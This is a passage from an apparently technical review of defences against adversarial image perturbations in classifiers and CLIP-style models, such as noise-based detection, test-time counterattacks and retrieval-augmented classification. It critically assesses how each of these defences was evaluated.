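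The figures for the adversarially trained classifier are harder to believe. By Tramèr's argument, they would imply that a classifier can be about 90% robust at 4/255, far above the best result in 2021 without extra training data. The comparison is loose, because the classifiers here may have been trained with extra data and Tramèr also counts rejected clean images as failures. Still, the figures are high enough to suggest that a better attack would lower them.

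With a perturbation limit of 8/255, BEYOND resisted adaptive attacks better with five copies than with 50. According to He and colleagues, this is because 50 copies include many similar ones, which give the attacker more information, while five very different copies are harder to satisfy at once. But an attacker who faces five copies can still optimise against 50. If that attack fools nearly all of the 50, it will usually fool most of any five drawn from them. The apparent advantage of five copies may therefore come from testing with an attack that used too few copies.

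A certificate rules out every δ within the limit, including those that no known method can find. Making optimisation difficult does not guarantee this. When two gradients cancel, one search method gets stuck with one particular loss, but a different loss, starting point or order of steps may still find a suitable δ. The certificate from randomised smoothing does not apply to BEYOND either. Fifty copies are enough for a small certificate, but the proof requires random Gaussian noise, and BEYOND's copies are fixed crops and colour changes.

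### False stability

BEYOND relies on adversarial images changing more than clean ones when the defender alters them. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025), published a year later, presents a defence that relies on adversarial images changing less than clean ones. The paper studies CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to give matching images and texts similar feature vectors. To classify an image without further training, the user writes a short text for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the text whose vector is closest to the image's.

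Xing and colleagues add a random noise pattern n to the image x and measure how far the feature vector f moves relative to its length:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

Xing and colleagues averaged τ over 100 images from each of 16 datasets. They found that adversarial images moved less than clean ones under weak noise, and they call this false stability. They suggest that the attack traps an image in a small region of feature space, and that weak noise cannot move it out.

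Their mathematical explanation is less convincing than the measurement. Weak noise n moves the features by about ‖Jn‖, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. They argue that PGD follows the directions in which the features respond most strongly, while random noise has only a tiny component in those directions. But random noise has only a tiny component in any single direction, and this is also true at clean images. The typical movement depends on the overall size of J. For the features to move less at the attacked image, J would have to be smaller there, and following steep directions does not guarantee that.

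The test-time counterattack (TTC) defence adds noise of up to 4/255 to the image, then uses τ to decide whether to alter it further. If τ is at least 0.2, a threshold chosen on clean images, TTC makes no further change. If τ is lower, TTC treats the image as suspiciously stable. It then uses PGD, normally an attack method, to change the image by up to 4/255 and push its features as far as possible from where they started. This step doesn't require the correct label.

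Against PGD at 1/255, TTC raised CLIP's average accuracy on the 16 datasets from 2.70% to 39.17%. Average clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 59.75%, though on ImageNet it fell by 10.3 percentage points. At 4/255, TTC raised average accuracy under attack from 0.09% to 20.63%. In all these tests the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not what the defender would do to the image. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can defeat such defences, and discuss those attacks separately.

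### The order reverses under strong noise

Xing and colleagues had already noticed that the features of adversarial images start to move disproportionately once the noise is strong enough. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) based a different test on this in *Beyond False Stability*. They measured how far CLIP's features moved as the noise increased, using eight datasets that include animals, cars, textures and satellite images. The features of adversarial images moved slightly less than those of clean images under weak noise, but much further under strong noise.

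The same reversal occurred with Gaussian noise and with attacks of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Strong changes to colour and geometry also moved adversarial images further than clean ones, which fits the results of BEYOND. So a defender can't interpret a stable feature vector without knowing how strongly the image was altered. A defender who accepts images that are stable under very weak noise may accept adversarial images more readily than clean ones. Calibrating on clean images would not reveal the mistake, because the false positive rate would still be correct.

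Malik and colleagues explain the reversal by suggesting that weak noise leaves an adversarial image inside the same trapped region, while strong noise pushes it out and back towards the features of ordinary noisy images. In their measurements, the features of attacked images became more like those of noisy clean images as the noise grew. Accuracy also recovered, and CLIP labelled 60.5% of the attacked images correctly when every image received noise of 48/255, twelve times the attacker's budget. In the tests of TTC, noise of 4/255 had achieved almost nothing.

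Their defence adds strong noise, up to 24/255, to one copy of the query and measures how far the features move. If they move more than 0.85, it sends the query to an existing defence such as TTC. Otherwise CLIP classifies the query as usual. Average accuracy on the eight datasets, with 100-step PGD attacks at 4/255, was as follows.

| | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a defence | 76.1% | 0.01% |
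| TTC applied to every image | 21.3% | 70.9% |
| TTC with its own weak-noise trigger | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| TTC with the strong-noise gate | 73.2% | 69.6% |

The gate's benefit is almost entirely on clean images. It left 90.34% of them alone, so as a detector it has a false positive rate of nearly 10%. Its threshold was also better tuned to these eight datasets than those of BEYOND and TTC, because Malik and colleagues chose it to maximise the average of clean and attacked accuracy on them. But the gate also helped on other datasets, raising TTC's average of clean and attacked accuracy from 56.1% to 66.2% on ImageNet and four variants of it.

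Malik and colleagues made the attacked images using CLIP alone, and the attacker did not know about the defence. They consider this realistic, since attackers can download CLIP but may not know how someone has deployed it. The results therefore don't measure how well the gate works against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could try to keep the features stable under strong noise, a strategy that belongs with the attacks on retrieval discussed later.

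In the table, TTC without a trigger labels only 21.3% of clean images correctly, because the counterattack damages an image that has no attack to undo. An attacker might therefore also succeed with only a change that sets off the trigger, because the counterattack itself could then cause the wrong label. It would take an experiment to find out whether this works in practice.

The signal also depends on the model. In two versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained adversarially, clean and adversarial images moved by about the same amount, so the gate could not tell them apart. Malik and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, since adversarial training should remove the fragile regions in which attacked images get trapped. The strong-noise test therefore cannot serve as a second layer of protection for an adversarially trained model.

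### ReACT-CLIP: adjusting the correction to the image

Two months later, the same three researchers and two others used weak and strong noise together. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, make one copy of the query with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.02 and another with 0.05. If the features move by d_low and d_high, the relative increase is

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low.

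An adversarial image tends to have a small d_low, because of false stability, and a large d_high, both of which raise r. For example, if a clean image's features move by d_low = 0.40 and d_high = 0.56, r is 0.4. If an attacked image's features move by d_low = 0.20 and d_high = 0.80, r is 3.

An earlier defence, DefendCLIP, used this ratio to decide whether to correct an image. ReACT-CLIP also uses it to decide how much to correct. It makes ten copies of the image and adds noise with standard deviation 0.03 + 0.042r, which in the invented example would be about 0.047 for the clean image and 0.156 for the attacked one. It then averages the copies' feature vectors and moves the query's vector in the direction of that average, by twice the distance between them. CLIP then classifies the moved vector.

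To leave clean images unchanged, ReACT-CLIP corrects an image only if r plus a second score is at least 0.7. The second score measures how much CLIP's label probabilities change when the defender slightly rotates, blurs and recolours the image. This score helps detect weak attacks, for which r is often as low as for clean images. With r alone, the system left 74.22% of clean images uncorrected and detected 85.15% of attacks at 1/255. With both scores, these figures rose to 95.44% and 93.24%. At 4/255 and above, the system detected at least 99.76% of attacks. These percentages cover only images that CLIP had originally labelled correctly.

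The tests on 12 datasets used a smaller CLIP model than those in the June paper. Clean accuracy was 65.38% with the defence and 66.52% without it. The table compares the defence's accuracy under ten-step PGD with that of TTC, which Malik, Aremu and colleagues retested on the same data.

| Attack budget | TTC | ReACT-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 32.35% | 58.47% |
| 4/255 | 23.31% | 61.04% |
| 8/255 | 9.74% | 59.92% |
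| 16/255 | 5.52% | 59.83% |

ReACT-CLIP does better at 4/255 than at 1/255, which is odd because an attacker who may change each value by 4/255 can also change it by only 1/255. Accuracy against the best possible attack therefore cannot rise with the budget, so the attacks at 4/255 and above were not the strongest available. PGD had found the strongest attacks it could against CLIP without a defence, and larger changes of that kind are easier to detect. Malik, Aremu and colleagues state that the attacker is unaware of the noise tests, the correction and the thresholds. They also ran PGD with 100 steps, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and AutoAttack, all with the attacker still unaware of the defence.

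The rule for the amount of noise was fitted using attacked images from Caltech256, which is also one of the 12 test datasets. This overlap is a minor concern because accuracy on ImageNet and four of its variants stayed above 41% at every budget, compared with 45.78% on clean images.

The paper also corrects a fault in how other researchers had measured defences of this type. Their tests attacked every image, including those that CLIP had already misclassified. PGD pushes an image away from its true label even when CLIP already has the label wrong. A correction that reverses the push can then move the image into the right category for the first time, and this is counted as a recovery from the attack even though CLIP was wrong before it. With aggressive settings, this method gave 85.3% accuracy under attack for a model that classifies only 66.5% of clean images correctly. At DefendCLIP's published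 settings the effect was smaller, adding 3.7 percentage points at 1/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. Malik, Aremu and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking only images that CLIP classifies correctly.

### VALD: comparing captions instead of labels

Many current systems describe an image in words instead of choosing a label from a list. Two correct captions can differ in wording, so counting matching answers no longer works. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) handles this in stages, and runs the stages that need more computation only on suspicious images.

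The defender makes ten copies of the query by cropping it slightly, hiding some pixels, blurring it and compressing it as a JPEG file. The captioning model's own image encoder turns the query and the copies into feature vectors. If the copies' vectors are on average close enough to the query's, the model captions the query as usual. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean images fail. For an image that fails, the model captions the query and all ten copies, and a second check compares the meanings of the captions. If the meanings differ too much, a larger language model writes a final caption from the details that most of the captions share.

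A false alarm here delays the answer but doesn't prevent it. Captioning takes 1.8 seconds without the defence, 1.9 seconds if the image passes the first check and 22.9 seconds if it goes through every stage. In a test where 95% of the images were clean, the average was 3.8 seconds. The system caught all the attacks in that test, but only about 57% of the images it flagged were adversarial, which means about 38 false alarms alongside 50 real attacks in a batch of 1,000.

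The thresholds worked less well on a second set of photographs, where the detector flagged more clean images. Most of the altered copies can also produce the same wrong answer. In one case, a noisy image showed two motorcycles, but the model reported three for most of the copies, and the final caption had three.

Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD with three captioning models and three published attacks. Two attacks, MF-ii and MixAttack, use the parameters of an image encoder, while the third, M-Attack, works without access to the target model. The system detected between 91.2% and 99.9% of the attacked images, depending on the model and the attack. The researchers scored the captions by how similar in meaning they were to captions written by people. For the model LLaVA, MF-ii lowered the score from 0.722 to 0.268, and VALD restored it to 0.716.

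The best strength depended on the type of alteration. Against M-Attack, replacing a light blur with a heavier one improved the score from 0.600 to 0.707, and stronger JPEG compression improved it from 0.653 to 0.701. For cropping and hiding pixels, mild alterations generally worked best.

None of the three attacks targets VALD as a whole, but M-Attack is close to an adaptive attack on VALD's cropping. M-Attack crops the image repeatedly while building the perturbation, so the perturbation survives cropping. When the defender used only crops, LLaVA's score under this attack was 0.359, no better than the 0.360 it had without a defence. With all four types of alteration it was 0.673. The mixture helped because M-Attack is built to withstand only one of the four, and Kadvil and colleagues did not test an attack built to withstand them all.

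## Predicting from visually similar reference images

Photographs from a reference collection, unlike altered copies of the query, do not contain the attacker's change δ. In 2019, Dubey and colleagues measured how much this helps a defender, using collections of up to 50 billion images.

Their defence replaces the classifier's answer instead of checking it. The defender finds the 50 reference images nearest to the query, averages the predictions the classifier made for them in advance, and returns the label with the highest average. The query passes only through the layers that compute its feature vector, so an attack that works only on the classifier's last layers has no effect.

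### Weighting the fifty predictions

Each stored prediction contains a probability for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Many web photographs show nothing that these labels describe, and the search sometimes returns one. For such photographs, the classifier tends to spread its probability thinly over many labels. Dubey and colleagues compared three weighting rules, two of which reduce the influence of these photographs.

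Uniform weighting gives every prediction the same weight, 1/50. Entropy weighting favours predictions that concentrate on a few labels:

w = ln C + Σ s_c ln s_c,

where C is the number of labels, s_c is the probability of label c, and the sum runs over all labels. The weight is 0 if all labels are equally likely and ln C, about 6.91 here, if one label has all the probability. Difference weighting compares the highest probability, s₁, with each of the next 20:

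w = (s₁ − s₂)³ + (s₁ − s₃)³ + … + (s₁ − s₂₁)³.

Suppose the classifier gives a dog photograph 90% for "golden retriever" and 10% for "Labrador", and gives a blurry photograph 30% for "teapot" and 10% for each of seven other labels. Entropy weighting gives the dog photograph 6.58 and the blurry one 4.93, which is a small difference. Difference weighting gives them 14.36 and 0.41, so the dog photograph counts 35 times as much.

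With a collection of one billion pictures, accuracy under attack was 41.5% with uniform weights, 42.9% with entropy weights and 46.2% with difference weights. With the ImageNet training set as the collection, the choice of weights made almost no difference. Every picture there belongs to one of the 1,000 classes, so the weights probably have little to filter out. Dubey and colleagues also tried a weighted vote in which each reference supports only its most probable label. With difference weights, the vote gave 43.7%, slightly worse than averaging the probabilities.

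### Accuracy against attackers who ignore the search

The main tests used ten steps of PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 6% of the image's ℓ2 norm. For an image of medium brightness, this allows a typical change of about 8/255 per pixel value. The attacker computed gradients on the defender's own ResNet-50 in the grey-box test and on a smaller network, a ResNet-18, in the black-box test. Neither attack accounted for the neighbour search. The table shows accuracy with difference weighting.

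| Reference collection | Clean | Grey-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50 alone) | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet training set, 1.3 million | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| Public Flickr photographs, 100 million | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| Random social media pictures, 50 billion | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |
| Social media pictures chosen by hashtag, 1 billion | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |

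The best collection recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in both settings, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by eight percentage points.

Adversarial images built on the ResNet-18 did almost as much damage as those built on the ResNet-50 when there was no defence, but much less when the defence was used. This is probably because the retriever takes its features from the same ResNet-50, so an attacker who computes gradients through that network also moves the query's feature vector, even without trying to. Dubey and colleagues suggest that future defences should make the retriever and the classifier less similar.

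They did not use the neighbours to reject images, but their figures put limits on how well that would have worked. On clean images the classifier was right 76.1% of the time and the neighbours 68.1%, so the classifier was right and the neighbours wrong on at least 8% of them. Rejecting every image on which the two disagreed would therefore have rejected at least 8% of clean images. By the same reasoning, it would have caught at least 42.4% of the grey-box attacks.

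A defence that needs far fewer resources did nearly as well in the grey-box test. Averaging the classifier's predictions over a sampled neighbourhood, made of random crops of the query, gave 45.6% accuracy under attack and 65.2% on clean images. Using a billion reference images improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over crop averaging when the attacker was unaware of either defence. The reference images had a larger advantage in the black-box test, with 58.7% accuracy against 51.2% for crop averaging. Image quilting, which rebuilds the query from small patches of clean pictures, reached 61.8% in that test but labelled only 41.4% of clean images correctly.

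Accuracy also doesn't measure how far a wrong label is from the correct one. Dubey and colleagues found that when the neighbours gave a wrong label, it was often a similar one, such as Labrador for a golden retriever. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter would gain nothing from such an error. But the attacks in these tests were untargeted, and Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who aims for a particular label is more likely to get one unrelated to the correct one.

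### Collection size, choice of pictures, k and layer

Accuracy on both clean and attacked images grew roughly with the logarithm of the collection's size, so the defender has to double the collection each time to gain about the same number of percentage points.

The choice of pictures mattered too. For the hashtag collection, Dubey and colleagues kept only pictures with at least one of 1,500 hashtags that match ImageNet labels. At equal size, this collection beat randomly chosen pictures by one to four points. That alone hardly explains why one billion chosen pictures did better than 50 billion random ones, since the random collection was more than five doublings larger. The 50-billion collection also used a more heavily compressed feature vector to save storage, which probably reduced its accuracy.

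Accuracy improved as k, the number of neighbours, increased to about 50, then levelled off. The billion-picture collection performed better than a 100-million-picture version at every k tested.

The choice of network layer trades clean accuracy against robustness. Features from late layers gave higher accuracy overall, but features from early layers lost less as the attack grew stronger, because a small change to the pixels has passed through fewer layers that could amplify it. However, early features also respond to differences unrelated to the label, such as lighting or background texture, so the nearest references are more often pictures of something else. Dubey and colleagues chose a late layer for their main experiments.

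The low clean accuracy with the ImageNet training set reflects the older feature extractor. In 2024, Geirhos and colleagues reached 83.6% with the same 1.3 million pictures, stored labels and a newer feature extractor. A defender today would therefore not need a billion pictures to get good accuracy on clean images. This result does not show whether better features also resist attacks.

### Attacks that take the search into account

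Dubey and colleagues then wrote two attacks for an attacker who knows about the defence. Both start by finding the query's 50 nearest neighbours in a collection that the attacker holds.

The prediction attack adds the neighbours to the usual PGD loss. Write h for the classifier, y for the true label and x′ for a neighbour. One step is

x ← x + ε · sign[ ∇L(h(x), y) + γ Σ ∇L(h(x′), y) ],

with γ = 0.05 and the sum over the 50 neighbours. The first term makes the classifier mislabel the query. The sum finds a pattern that would make it mislabel the neighbours as well, if someone added the pattern to them. This is an indirect way to attack the defence, because the neighbours' stored predictions stay the same whatever happens to the query. The attack also keeps the initial list of neighbours throughout, so it never checks whether the query has started to retrieve other references.

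The feature attack targets the retriever, whose feature vector is g(x). It tries to increase the distance between the query and its original neighbours:

x ← x + ε · sign[ Σ ∇‖g(x′) − g(x)‖² ].

The paper's formulas take the gradient with respect to the neighbour's pixels, but Dubey and colleagues probably meant the query's pixels. In the feature attack, if the network responds similarly to both pictures, following the gradient as written would move the query closer to its neighbours.

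In the white-box test, the attacker had the network, the feature extractor and the same billion pictures as the defender. The defence gave only limited protection, and Dubey and colleagues conclude that it breaks in this setting. Stronger attacks are easy to imagine, since both of their attacks ran for only ten steps and neither steers the query towards a chosen wrong category. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) suggests using an existing attack that makes one picture's internal features match another's.

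### What the attacker gains from a copy of the collection

Two further experiments varied how much of the collection the attacker knew. The defender had 500 million pictures, and the attacker used the feature attack.

In one experiment, the attacker held a random part of the defender's collection, and accuracy fell as that part grew. A larger part gives the attacker more pictures and also more overlap with the defender's collection, so this experiment cannot separate the two effects. In the other experiment, the attacker always had 500 million pictures, and Dubey and colleagues varied how many of them were also in the defender's collection. Accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap increased, but the defence remained effective when the overlap was small.

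Both experiments test the effect of the attacker's knowledge. The attacker could not add, relabel or delete pictures in the defender's collection in either experiment, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against reference poisoning.

Dubey and colleagues assume that few attackers can assemble the same pictures, and add that the defender can randomise which ones to use. This argument applies only to private collections, because anyone can download the Flickr or ImageNet pictures. The private collections also gave the best results.

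A more basic reason to doubt the value of keeping the collection secret is that an attacker who has the feature extractor can push the query's feature vector away from its starting point without using any collection. The TTC defence for CLIP does this to suspicious images. If the vector moves far enough, it will end up far from its correct neighbours in almost any collection. It is also unclear why a different set of 500 million pictures should be so much less useful to the attacker. If they come from the same website, the nearest ones should lie in much the same region of feature space as the defender's. The overlap result may therefore be a weakness of this particular attack, which depends on a list of specific neighbours. An attack that ignores the collection would settle this, but Dubey and colleagues did not run one.

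### Combining features instead of predictions

Zhao and Cho (2018) had already attacked their own defence in this way. The defence, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, combines the feature vectors of the retrieved pictures and labels the result with a trained classifier, without a vote among the references.

1. Retrieve the 5 or 10 references nearest to the query.
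2. Compute a score for each reference from its feature vector and the query's, using a matrix of weights that the system learns during training.
3. Turn the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
4. Take the weighted average of the references' feature vectors, and classify that average.

The classifier receives a point in the convex hull of the references' features (the set of all their weighted averages) instead of the query's own features. An attacker can therefore influence the answer only by changing the weights or which references the system retrieves. To make the classifier reliable throughout the convex hull, Zhao and Cho also train it with local mixup, which uses random mixtures of neighbouring pictures' features, each with a matching mixture of their labels.

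Zhao and Cho test two kinds of attack. In a direct attack, the attacker knows everything except the retrieval part. In a retrieval attack, the attacker has the retriever's feature extractor and the ordinary classifier they originally trained with it, and fools this classifier, hoping that the changed features will also disturb the search. The attacker never sees the reference collection.

The table shows results on ImageNet for the retrieval attack, which uses a method similar to PGD. A prediction counts as correct if the true label is among the five most probable. Zhao and Cho measure the size of the attack by its mean squared change, converted here to a typical change per pixel value.

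| Typical change | Ordinary network | With retrieved features |
|---|---|---|
| none | 88.98% | 77.68% |
| 0.8/255 | 9.59% | 77.28% |
| 1.1/255 | 3.57% | 64.97% |
| 1.6/255 | 1.82% | 17.67% |

Zhao and Cho attribute most of the protection to the retriever, which often still returned pictures of similar things after an attack. On ImageNet, this held only for very small changes. Accuracy collapsed as the change grew from 1.1/255 to 1.6/255, although the attacker had no reference pictures and did not optimise the attack to alter the search result. The defence worked better on CIFAR-10. With 10 references and local mixup, it labelled 54.36% of images correctly at a typical change of 2.3/255, compared with 2.59% for the ordinary network.

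Retrieving images by their raw pixels would be an extreme remedy. Zhao and Cho point out that invisible changes could then do little to disturb the search, but that accuracy on clean images would suffer. Dubey and colleagues found the same trade-off between early and late layers.

*Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks against Adversarial Examples*, the conference version of Zhao and Cho's paper, also reports a direct PGD attack with the 6% budget that Dubey and colleagues used. The defence labelled 25.9% of attacked ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary network, but it lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures from 69.5% to 60.2%. Retrieving extra references and choosing 10 of them at random raised accuracy under attack to 28.4%.

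With the ImageNet training set as their collection, Dubey and colleagues got 28.6% accuracy in their grey-box test. This suggests that the larger collection accounts for most of the later system's advantage, though the comparison is rough because the two systems used different networks. Zhao and Cho's learned weights did help on clean images, where they got 60.2%, compared with 47.1% for Dubey and colleagues using the same reference pictures.

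Neither version of the paper tests an attacker who knows the whole system, including the collection. Zhao and Cho assume that the collection stays hidden.

### The Delft study

Braakman (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmentation for Adversarial Robust Visual Classification*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applied the idea to a modern feature extractor, DINOv2. The attacker in this study can read the reference collection but not change it. The collection holds the feature vectors of up to 50,000 training pictures. Each reference i receives a weight that depends on its cosine similarity s_i to the query:

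w_i = exp(s_i/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the nearest references dominate. The system adds up the weighted reference vectors to get an average, ê, and blends it with the query's own vector, e:

(1 − α)e + αê.

A small trained network classifies the blend. The value of α sets how much the system relies on the references, from not at all at α = 0 to completely at α = 1.

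Against 50-step PGD at 16/255, every blend that Braakman tested on ImageNet scored 0.0% except α = 1, which scored 64.7%. Clean accuracy at α = 1 was 79.0%, only about three points lower than without references. These results would be remarkable if they held, because the Swin-L described earlier, which was trained on attacked images, kept 62.3% under AutoAttack at only 4/255.

Braakman also ran Square Attack, which changes random squares of the picture and keeps the changes that help the attack. It uses no gradients or other information about the network's interior. The table compares both attacks at α = 1.

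| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Clean | PGD, white-box | Square Attack, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16/255 | 79.0% | 64.7% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 8/255 | 80.1% | 74.7% | 38.0% |
| German traffic signs | 16/255 | 90.7% | 61.1% | 28.0% |

A white-box attacker can also run Square Attack, so true white-box accuracy on CIFAR-100 is at most about 38%. Square Attack, a random search, found many adversarial images that PGD missed. This is a typical sign of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the direction that a gradient attack should follow without removing the adversarial images. The difference on ImageNet is small and could be due to chance, since Braakman tested Square Attack on only 250 pictures. Braakman suggests that random search works better on small pictures, but the gap is similar on traffic signs, with the same budget as on ImageNet.

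The temperature offers a likely explanation. Suppose the nearest reference has a similarity of 0.80 and the next one 0.79. At τ = 0.00001, the weight of the next reference is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times that of the nearest, which a computer stores as zero. A slight change to the query then leaves the result exactly the same, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. At τ = 0.001, the ratio is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. The gradient is still small, but PGD can follow it because it uses only the sign. On CIFAR-100, Braakman found that the protection against PGD depended on a low temperature and disappeared completely at higher ones. The thesis suggests a different reason, that relying on the single closest reference prevents small movements from changing the weights.

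The other blends support the suspicion of gradient masking. At α = 0.99, the query's own vector makes up only 1% of the blend, but that 1% provides a usable gradient, and PGD reduced ImageNet accuracy to zero. Braakman also compared the blended vectors of clean and attacked pictures, and found them strongly similar only at α = 1. Since 99% of the blend comes from the references at α = 0.99, the attack had probably changed which references the system retrieved. If so, the same attacked pictures might also fool the system at α = 1. This would be easy to test, but Braakman does not report doing so.

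The references may still have provided some protection, since accuracy under Square Attack without them was 3.6% on ImageNet and 0.4% on CIFAR-100. But accuracy under Square Attack is also an upper limit. If the nearest reference alone determines the output, the output stays constant until a different reference becomes the nearest, and random search gets little feedback before then.

In a separate experiment on indoor scenes, Braakman used a search that picks exactly 64 references, with a different feature extractor and trained weights. With a perturbation budget of about 13/255, accuracy was 58.3% after one step of PGD, 25.3% after ten and 18.9% after 30. The undefended model had zero accuracy after ten steps. The defended model's accuracy was still falling at 30 steps, so a longer attack might have reduced it further.

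### Newer retrievers under attack

Later tests of image retrieval confirm that good features are not automatically robust. Place-recognition systems work out where someone took a photograph by finding the most similar picture in a collection with known locations. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) attacked two such systems with a version of PGD that targets the ranking of reference pictures. A perturbation of only 1/255 reduced the share of queries with a correct first result to 0.0% for one system on all four test sets, and to at most 0.2% for the other. These systems rely on only the nearest picture, so a vote among 50 might be harder to reverse.

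The same paper sets out checks for gradient masking. Accuracy under attack must not rise with the perturbation budget, must fall to about zero when the budget is very large, and must not change when the attacker takes five times as many steps or restarts three times. Braakman's PGD tests stopped at 16/255, so they do not show whether the Delft classifier would pass the second check.

Systems that retrieve material before answering questions about a picture have the same weakness. *HV-Attack* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) made both the retrieval and the answers worse by changing only the user's picture.

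A larger feature extractor may not help. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compared three sizes of DINOv2 in a system that finds defects by comparing images with a few normal examples. The smallest model, with 22 million parameters, worked best, and its advantage over the larger ones grew under attack. The paper attributes this to small pixel changes growing as they pass through more layers.

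Adversarial training of the retriever has had more success. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* uses a method called FARE, which needs no labels. It looks for the change δ that moves a picture's features furthest from those that the original network gave the clean picture, then trains the new network φ to reduce that distance:

‖φ_original(x) − φ(x + δ)‖².

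This directly reduces how far an attacker can move the query in feature space, so fewer references are at risk of dropping out of the retrieved set.

The paper tested the effect on a basic step of retrieval, deciding which of two pictures is more similar to a third. One ordinary CLIP model was right 85.1% of the time, but an attack of size 4/255 on the third picture reduced this to 0.0%. After FARE training, the same model was right 71.8% of the time under attack and 91.1% of the time on clean pictures, even though adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy.

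The gain also appeared in a filter that detects unsafe pictures by retrieving similar ones. On clean pictures, CLIP and another ordinary retriever, DreamSim, were more than 90% accurate, and the FARE-trained retriever was close to them. When the attacker tried to make unsafe pictures pass as safe, with a budget of 8/255, the ordinary retrievers' accuracy fell below 40%. The FARE-trained retriever was still about 75% accurate, although its training had used attacks of only 4/255.

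## How the test differs from feature-space defences

In a feature-space defence, the defender looks at the query's activations, the numbers the network's layers compute for it, and rejects the query if they lie in an unusual place. A consistency test instead checks whether the output stays the same when the input or the references change.

A feature-space score has the form s(g(x), R), where g(x) is the query's activations and R is the stored activations of other images (the references). It needs one query and no second answer. A consistency score compares two answers, such as the labels of the query and a cropped copy, or the classifier's label and the references' vote.

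An image can pass one kind of check and fail the other. A photo of a golden retriever taken from an odd angle may have unusual features but keep the same label under every crop. A photo of a dog that looks half golden retriever and half Labrador may have ordinary features, yet a slight crop can change its label. To get past a feature-space check, an attacker has to give the altered image features that are typical for the network, whereas getting past a consistency test requires the wrong label to stay the same under small changes such as crops.

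### Deep k-nearest neighbours

When an attack makes a network classify a photograph of a dog as a teapot, the photograph's nearest neighbours must change from dogs to teapots somewhere between the pixels and the output. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) looks for this change by retrieving neighbours at every layer.

1. Store the activations of every training image at every layer.
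2. At each layer, find the k training images nearest to the query. Papernot and McDaniel use k = 75 and cosine similarity.
3. For each possible label j, count the neighbours, over all layers, that do not carry label j. This count is the nonconformity α(x, j).
4. Compute the same count for a set of held-out calibration images, using their true labels.
5. Give each label a p-value, the share of calibration images whose count is at least as high as α(x, j).

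The system returns the label with the highest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility.

Here is an invented example with handwritten digits, four layers and 750 calibration images. The query has 4 × 75 = 300 neighbours, of which 180 are 3s, 90 are 8s and 30 are other digits. The count against "3" is therefore 120, and the count against "8" is 210. Suppose 30 calibration images have a count of 120 or more, and three have a count of 210 or more. The p-values are

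p("3") = 30/750 = 0.04 and p("8") = 3/750 = 0.004.

The system returns "3" with a credibility of 4%. Its confidence, which Papernot and McDaniel define as one minus the second-highest p-value, is 99.6%. So "3" fits the image much better than any other label, but only one in 25 clean digits fits its correct label this badly.

A defender who rejects every query with a credibility of 5% or less will reject at most about 5% of ordinary clean images, by the same conformal reasoning as in the threshold rule of Yun and colleagues. The defender will reject unusual clean images more often. For a network trained on digits, the average credibility was 6% for pictures of letters and 9% for digits rotated by 45 degrees. Low credibility therefore shows that the training data provide little support for a label, whether or not anyone has attacked the image.

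Papernot and McDaniel first tested attackers who knew the network but ignored the neighbours. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, an attack by Carlini and Wagner and the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, each cut the network's accuracy to 4.7%. Classifying by the neighbours' labels raised it to 80.5% against the first attack but only 17.9% against the second. On handwritten digits, the neighbours gave 94.4% and 16.8%. The Carlini and Wagner attack was set to stop as soon as the label changed, so many neighbours in the early layers still had the right label. These figures count every prediction. Rejecting those with low credibility would help, since they include most of the remaining errors. Papernot and McDaniel also attacked the neighbour search itself, which is discussed with the other attacks on retrieval.

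### Local intrinsic dimensionality

In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) measure how fast the number of neighbours around an image grows with distance, without using labels. Doubling the radius takes in about four times as many neighbours if the images lie on a flat sheet, and about eight times as many if they fill a solid. The growth rate therefore gives a local dimension, which need not be a whole number.

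With r₁ to r_k for the distances to the k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

LID(x) = − 1 / [ (1/k) Σ ln(r_i / r_k) ].

If most neighbours are nearly as far away as the kth, the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0, and the LID is high.

Clean images vary in relatively few ways, so their features lie near a low-dimensional surface. An attacker can change every pixel value independently and will usually push the image off that surface. Ma and colleagues therefore expect an adversarial image's neighbours to come from several surfaces at once and together span more dimensions.

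Applied to the five distances of each invented query in the worked example of the full test, the formula gives an LID of 5.5 for the clean golden retriever, 24.0 for the adversarial image near the boundary, and 8.7 for the one deep among the teapots. Five neighbours are too few for a reliable estimate, but the pattern makes sense. The second image has a much higher LID than the clean one, while the third, which the consistency test wrongly accepted, looks almost normal. By mean distance to the neighbours, a simpler score, the third image would look the most ordinary of the three, at 0.17 compared with 0.23 for the clean one.

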